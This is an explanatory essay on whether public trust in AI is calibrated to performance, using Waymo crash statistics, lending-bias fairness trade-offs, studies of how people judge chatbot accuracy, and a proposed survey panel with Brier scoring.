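The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. She thinks the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Companies and politicians often talk as if more trust were always better, a view O'Neill rejects. The people who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. By O'Neill's standard, a poll that shows rising trust in AI is good news only if the AI deserves it.

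Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* notes that misplaced trust can still be valuable to people whose business is deceiving others. An AI company can therefore profit from trust that its product doesn't deserve, which is a reason to be wary when it campaigns for more trust.

Placing trust well doesn't require proof. According to a lecture on the University of Cambridge's website, people who have proof don't need trust, and those who trust without it will sometimes be let down. A passenger who chose a car with an excellent record and was unlucky didn't necessarily misjudge it.

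Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can fail to match what a machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of those capabilities. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

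A person can avoid both errors on average and still have poor resolution, meaning that her trust hardly varies between good and bad systems. If three chatbots are right 60%, 80% and 97% of the time, and she trusts each about 80%, she will believe the worst one too often and the best one not often enough. Trust can also lack specificity. It has functional specificity if it distinguishes between the things a system does, and temporal specificity if it changes as the system or the situation changes.

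People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily overtrust it. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people with a complacent attitude to automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while less complacent people detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. This is only one surprising result, but it is a reason not to assume that a trusting public is gullible.

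### From one person to a whole public

Lee and See mostly had operators in mind, such as pilots, who watch a machine and can take over. Most people have less contact with AI systems than that, and some systems make decisions about people who never chose to use them. Calibration for a whole public involves four conditions.

Trust should vary with the task, since a chatbot that summarizes emails well may be bad at calculating medicine doses. It should rise or fall as the system gets better or worse. It should also differ between people who face different error rates, so a calibrated public will often disagree about the same system. If a speech recognition system gets 95% of words right for people with one accent and 75% for people with another, the second group should trust it less.

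Finally, trust should rest on evidence that people can check, because otherwise they would trust the right amount only by luck. Someone who trusts a car because she liked the advertisement would trust it just as much if it were unsafe. Few people have time to analyze crash data, but they can rely on independent researchers who have, if companies publish the data.

The public's average trust can match an AI's accuracy even when none of these conditions holds. Suppose an AI answers 80% of medical questions correctly and 100 people each ask it one. Half of them think it is always right, and the other half think it is right 60% of the time, so their average is exactly 80%. The 50 who overtrust it accept every answer, including about 10 wrong ones. If the other 50 ignore its answers, they reject about 40 correct ones. Lee and See define calibration for one person's trust, and nobody's trust is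 calibrated in this example.

The average and spread of public trust can both be correct even when everyone's level of trust is wrong. This would happen if the two accent groups were the same size and the system deserved 95% trust from one and 75% from the other, but the first group trusted it at 75% and the second at 95%.

Average trust is more useful for understanding collective decisions than individual ones. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug because they misjudged an AI system isn't helped by other people's opposite errors. But if half of voters overtrust a system and half undertrust it, they may compromise on rules close to those that calibrated voters would choose.

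### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs the best-documented robotaxis, analyzed 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. At those rates, the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile trip is about 1 in 300,000 in a Waymo, compared with 1 in 53,000 in an ordinary car. Passengers' trust can be compared with rates like these to judge whether it is calibrated.

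A company's analysis of its own product deserves suspicion, but anyone can download the data behind this one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organization, also did its own study. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes across all those serious enough that a person would typically report them to the police.

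| City | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Difference | Difference in police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |

The two sets of differences cover different years and different kinds of crashes, and IIHS had little data from Austin. Still, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco looks very large or moderate depending on which crashes a person cares about.

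The right level of trust also depends on who would otherwise be driving. Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver who switches to a Waymo probably reduces her risk by less than 82%. The cities in the analysis get little snow, so someone in Buffalo has almost no relevant evidence. Waymo also acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and there is no known standard for how much to trust driverless cars in general.

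On freeways, though, Waymo's cars have had problems. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

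The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because Waymo's analysis excludes freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a comparison. Anyone who assumed the figure covered freeways was trusting the cars too much. Someone who now refuses a ride across town because of the ban may be trusting them too little, unless they have reason to think the same fault also makes the cars dangerous on city streets.

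The episode also shows how hard it is for passengers to keep up with a changing system. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. In November, regulators concluded that the changes hadn't worked. Passengers couldn't have learned this from Waymo's published crash rates, because those exclude freeways and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the November incidents. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limits and the remote staff who help the cars out of trouble.

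Polls suggest that Americans trust self-driving cars less than the cars' record on city streets would justify. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports a 2025 survey by the motoring organization AAA in which six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one. That last share was 9% a year earlier and, according to Kelley Blue Book, 15% in 2022. Waymo has driven most of its 271.3 million miles since the end of 2024, so opinion may have changed since the survey.

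Few people have direct experience with driverless cars. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that more than nine in ten adults had never ridden in one. In a survey from February and March, Batur and Pendyala, of Arizona State University, found that about one in 14 had taken a ride.

But AAA's 13% measures how many people trust self-driving cars, not how much they trust them, and the question covered every manufacturer and every road. It is reasonable to distrust a company that hides its mileage. Some people may also accept Waymo's numbers but refuse a ride because they hate being unable to take the wheel or don't want to put taxi drivers out of work. If people in San Francisco believed that Waymo's cars injure people more often than human drivers do, that would be clear evidence of undertrust.

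### Biased decisions

Whether a crash injured somebody is a question of fact, but people can agree on everything a lending system did and still disagree about whether it was biased. Suppose a bank's AI decides on 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and fewer people in group B would repay, perhaps because past discrimination left them with lower incomes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
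| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 250 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 400 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Approved, of all applicants | 500 (50%) | 350 (35%) |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 80% | 57% |

The system is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. It is unfair if fairness means equal approval rates. It is also unfair, this time in favor of group B, if fairness means approved borrowers in both groups are equally likely to repay.

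The bank can't satisfy everyone by tuning the system. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the bank approves some people who default, equal error rates will leave approved borrowers in group B less likely to repay.

Trust in the system "to be unbiased" therefore has no correct level until somebody defines "unbiased". An applicant in group B who knows she would repay can trust it as much as a similar applicant in group A, while a campaigner who wants equal approval rates can distrust it completely, and both can be calibrated. Computer scientists can calculate the rates, but they have no special authority to choose between the definitions. In a Pew survey, 55% of both the public and experts said they were highly concerned about bias, but it is hard to know what to conclude from this because the two groups may have meant different things.

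Evidence is also harder to get than it is for cars. Applicants see only their own results, so they depend on an auditor who can compare groups. Gresham College's lecture supports audits that reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness, but notes that much recent auditing has produced mistrust. Even a good auditor has to estimate the error rates in the table, because the bank finds out whether approved applicants repay but not whether rejected applicants would have.

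As with driving, the human alternative matters too. A person could rightly have little trust in the AI and even less in the bank's loan officers.

### Catastrophe

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust in a machine: its performance, the process it uses, and the purpose its designers built it for. Passengers can judge Waymo's cars largely by performance. Past performance is nearly useless for judging the risk of AI catastrophe, because the fear is that future systems will be more capable than today's and behave differently.

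Judgments about catastrophe therefore have to rest on process and purpose. Even researchers don't fully understand how large language models reach their answers, so much depends on purpose, such as whether a company would delay a profitable product to make it safer. Trust in companies and regulators thus matters more here than it does for cars. Lee and See note that trust with only one basis can be fragile, which may partly explain why a single resignation at Anthropic caused such alarm.

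Without a record of outcomes, nobody can show that a person who puts the risk at 0.12% is better calibrated than one who puts it at 20%. But we can judge how they reason. Their estimates should be consistent, so they should never rate extinction by 2050 as more likely than extinction by 2100. They should be able to state the best argument against their own view and name evidence that would change their minds, and they should change their minds if that evidence appears.

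Good reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct estimate, or even agreement. The two sides' estimates in the adversarial collaboration still differed by a factor of more than 160 after eight weeks, so at least one side must be badly wrong about the risk despite reasoning carefully.

Bad reasoning is easier to detect. When a survey's format changed, the same people's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. At least one of those estimates must be wildly wrong, whatever the true risk is.

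## How could calibrated public trust be measured?

To measure whether trust is calibrated, researchers need to know both how much people trust a system on a task and how well it performs that task. Trust polls measure only the first. Researchers can measure both by having people predict a system's answers, watching whether they follow its advice, or scoring their forecasts about AI. So far they have mostly done this with small groups of paid volunteers rather than a sample of the whole public.

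### What trust polls leave out

In June 2025, YouGov found that 50% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, up from 43% in March. People may have trusted chatbots too much in March and become better calibrated by June, or their trust may have been about right in March and become too low as chatbots improved. YouGov's figures fit both possibilities because it didn't test how accurate any chatbot was.

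The 50% is also a share of people, not a level of trust. A pharmacist who thinks a chatbot is right 90% of the time might answer "not much" because her work requires far higher accuracy. A student who thinks it is right 70% of the time might be happy with that. The pharmacist would look less trusting in the poll, even though she believes the chatbot is more accurate than the student does.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and only 3% had a lot. These answers are even harder to compare with performance, because a chief executive has no error rate and the question doesn't specify what people might trust the leaders to do. Pollsters could instead ask about something checkable, such as whether a company will publish a promised safety report before it releases its next model.

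Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a 2023 survey that asked Americans separately about trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favor regulation, while people who trusted the companies or the technology more were less likely to favor restrictions. These findings don't show which group's trust was deserved.

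Asking people how well they judge AI doesn't show whether their trust is calibrated. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of chatbots' answers, and 81% reported coming across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. But people can only report the errors they notice, so someone who believed every false answer would report none and might feel very confident. Ratings from people who have just used a system may not be much better, since *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that such ratings reflect expectations more than performance.

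### Predicting what a system will get right

The most direct test of calibration has three steps:

1. Researchers put questions with known answers to an AI system and record which ones it gets right.
2. Participants see each question, with or without the system's answer, and give the probability that the answer is correct.
3. Researchers compare those probabilities with the results.

Researchers often score the predictions with the Brier score. For each question, they square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. The Brier score is the average of these squares. Lower is better, a perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

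Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time. Ana gives it an 80% chance of being right on every question. She scores 0.2², or 0.04, whenever the chatbot is right and 0.8², or 0.64, whenever it is wrong. Her average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Ben says 95% for easy questions and 65% for hard ones:

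- Easy questions: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475
- Hard questions: 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275
- Average: 0.1375

Ana and Ben are both calibrated, because the chatbot is right as often as they predict. Only Ben's predictions have resolution, so he knows to check the chatbot's answers to hard questions, while Ana has no reason to check one answer rather than another.

In this example, the Brier score equals 0.16 plus calibration error minus resolution. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and how often the chatbot is right when they state it. Resolution is the average squared gap between the chatbot's accuracy on questions the person gives the same probability and its overall accuracy of 80%.

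| What the person says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for easy questions, 65% for hard ones | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| 80% for every question | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 99% for every question | 0.0361 | 0 | 0.1961 |
| 65% for easy questions, 95% for hard ones | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |

The average confidence of the person in the last row equals the chatbot's accuracy, 80%, but she gets the worst score because she trusts the chatbot most on the questions it most often gets wrong. Researchers who compared only the averages would miss this problem.

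The Brier score also rewards honesty. If Ana believes the chatbot is right 80% of the time but says 100% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20. Researchers can therefore pay people for good scores without encouraging them to exaggerate. In *Human learning about AI performance*, Raux (2023) planned to pay participants using a binarized scoring rule, under which a better prediction gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize.

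### What people miss about chatbots

People seem to be poor at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

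The team measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that they had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models contained useful information about their likely errors that was missing from their explanations.

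People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This finding is less certain, because the team deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone whose trust in the models suited everyday use could look overconfident on such a test. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the poor discrimination, because a mixture of sure and unsure answers should have been easier to tell apart.

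Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at spotting errors. Explanations that began "I am not sure" made them less confident. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably because most had no expertise to rely on when they doubted the model.

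These models are old, but newer research suggests the problem remains. The models tested in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time, and they were more overconfident on harder questions. A user who believed them would overtrust them most on the questions where she most needed help. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people who tried to predict a chatbot's behavior from its instructions did poorly until they saw displays of the model's internal activity.

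Even a model's internal confidence is a limited guide to whether its answers are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Of 100 original answers, at most 37 right ones and about two wrong ones would remain. A person with no knowledge of the subject can't be expected to do better, so researchers shouldn't hold the public to a perfect score.

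### Generalizing from a few answers

Most users see only a few of a chatbot's answers and have to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often made inferences that would have been reasonable about a person but were wrong about the model. In one case, people became more confident in a model's arithmetic after seeing it calculate an economic quantity correctly, but it then failed a simple sum.

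So a better model can produce worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. People who try the first soon learn to use it only for arithmetic, but those who see the second solve an advanced calculus problem may trust it with basic calculus too and get wrong answers.

Vafa and colleagues estimated how well eight models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched them best for users who would rely on an answer they considered at least 50% likely to be right. For users who required 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the best model scored only 0.392. The result also came from a computer model of people's beliefs rather than from people using GPT-4.

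*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people make some of these mistakes because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. ChatGPT solved 82% of the study's 414 school mathematics problems, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people could solve it. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it a lower chance on problems that people find harder. Because this variation was unrelated to ChatGPT's success, they would have scored better by giving every problem the same probability, as long as their average prediction was about right.

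In another of their experiments, people chose between a human and an AI for two kinds of problem. The human was better at one kind (78% to 66%) and the AI at the other (66% to 23%). After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of those who saw a humanlike AI with a name still chose the AI for both kinds, compared with 15% of those who saw a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but it suggests that practice alone doesn't guarantee good resolution.

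*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that uneven abilities can make a model hard to use productively even if it is very good on average. A single public "trust in AI" score would hide the differences in performance between tasks that users need to know about.

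### Following good advice and rejecting bad

People don't always act on their stated trust. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which reports three studies with 2,691 participants, found that people also underestimate how often they would use AI.

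*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures behavior by having people make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. It excludes cases where the advice matches the first decision, because nobody can tell whether someone who already agreed relied on the AI. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| First decision | AI's advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the AI's advice |
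|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

Researchers then calculate how often people switched when they should have (relative AI reliance) and how often they kept their answer when they should have (relative self-reliance). Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

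Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 71.9% of the time. They therefore switched to incorrect advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to correct advice. The researchers took the 71.9% figure as a sign that people could recognize bad advice, but people who switched about 30% of the time, whether or not the advice was correct, would have produced nearly the same results.

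When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgment, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to incorrect advice 30.6% of the time. With the highlights, people seem to have become modestly better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, though the rise in correct switching was only just statistically significant. Average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behavior.

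Other experiments give little evidence that explanations reliably help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice.

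*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of this kind and found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance. Twenty of the studies used novices, who may have had little basis for rejecting advice.

A high rate of over-reliance isn't always a mistake, either. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 60% of the time, and she can't tell which answers are wrong. She does best by always following the AI, but her relative self-reliance is then zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It measures the loss from following advice too much or too little separately from the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

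A test can also misrepresent the system people are judging. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but the researchers needed enough errors to measure how people responded, so they chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. A participant who correctly expected the AI to be usually right would have followed its advice too often in the experiment.

### Forecasts that come due

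Researchers can score public forecasts like those LEAP collects the same way they score predictions about a chatbot. They ask for the probability that something will happen by a certain date, then check whether it did. For example, if AI masters eight-hour software tasks in 2028, the public's median forecast of 2037 will be further off than the experts' forecast of 2030.

Forecasts don't take very long, and they show whether people's beliefs keep up with changing technology, which a test of today's chatbots can't. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts were about right on two tests of AI ability and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters neglected existing trends and others expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. The forecasters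 weren't a sample of the public.

AI results tend to be correlated, so a person who misjudges the pace of progress can get ten questions wrong for that one reason. Researchers therefore need questions whose answers depend on different factors, such as whether a state will lift a ban on driverless cars, whether a robotaxi company's injury rate will rise, and whether a chatbot's error rate on medical questions will fall below 5%.

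### A national panel

A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could combine all three methods with measures of what people read and what they think experts believe. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, ran an experiment on AI news with 1,491 participants from a nationally representative American panel. A larger version might recruit 3,000 adults from randomly selected home addresses and survey them every three months for two years.

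| Part of each survey | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Predictions | Give the probability that a current chatbot answered each of 20 questions correctly |
| Advice | Make ten decisions before and after seeing an AI's advice |
| Forecasts | Answer five questions about AI that will be settled within a year |
| Stated trust | Answer YouGov's and Quinnipiac's questions in their original wording |
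| Expert opinion | Estimate the median AI researcher's answer on extinction, and how far researchers' answers range |
| News | List the outlets they follow, with volunteers also letting researchers record the AI stories they open |

Repeating the test matters partly because 20 questions are too few to judge one person. In the earlier example, Ana would beat Ben by luck on a 20-question test nearly one time in five. After eight surveys, or 160 questions, the chance would be well below one in 100. The questions should come from a bank of several hundred, so that the results don't depend on a few odd ones. They should also resemble what people ask chatbots.

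Including the pollsters' questions would show what poll responses mean. If people who say they have "not much" trust in AI give chatbot answers a 75% chance of being right on average, and the chatbots are right 90% of the time, then that response usually indicates undertrust. If those people are also better than others at identifying wrong answers, their caution has some benefit.

Recording news exposure wouldn't show how the news affects people, because people choose what to read. Researchers could therefore randomly divide the panel into three groups. One would receive a short report every three months on how often popular chatbots were wrong on different tasks. Another would receive an accurate summary of expert forecasts, including their range, and the last would receive nothing. If the error reports work, they should improve people's resolution rather than just make them more suspicious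 of everything. If the expert summaries change what people believe researchers think but don't change people's own estimates, that would match the results of the climate experiments.

### What the panel could not measure

The panel could record people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe and whether they change in response to expert opinion or news, but it couldn't score the estimates for accuracy. Even if someone made good predictions about chatbots, that wouldn't show that their estimate of catastrophe was accurate.

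Rare failures would also be hard to study. If a chatbot gives a dangerous drug dose once in 10,000 answers, the panel's few hundred questions will probably include no such error. Someone who thinks the chatbot is safe 99.9% of the time would also get almost the same Brier score as someone who thinks it is safe 99.99% of the time, though the first person expects ten times as many dangerous answers.

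For biased decisions, researchers would have to choose a definition of fairness before they could score anyone's trust. No score could show how much error people should accept.

Finally, taking part would change the participants. After judging 160 answers, they will think more carefully about chatbots than their neighbors do, especially if researchers tell them their scores. Adding new people to every survey would show how large this effect is. It wouldn't account for people who refuse to join a study about AI, some of whom may refuse because they distrust AI.
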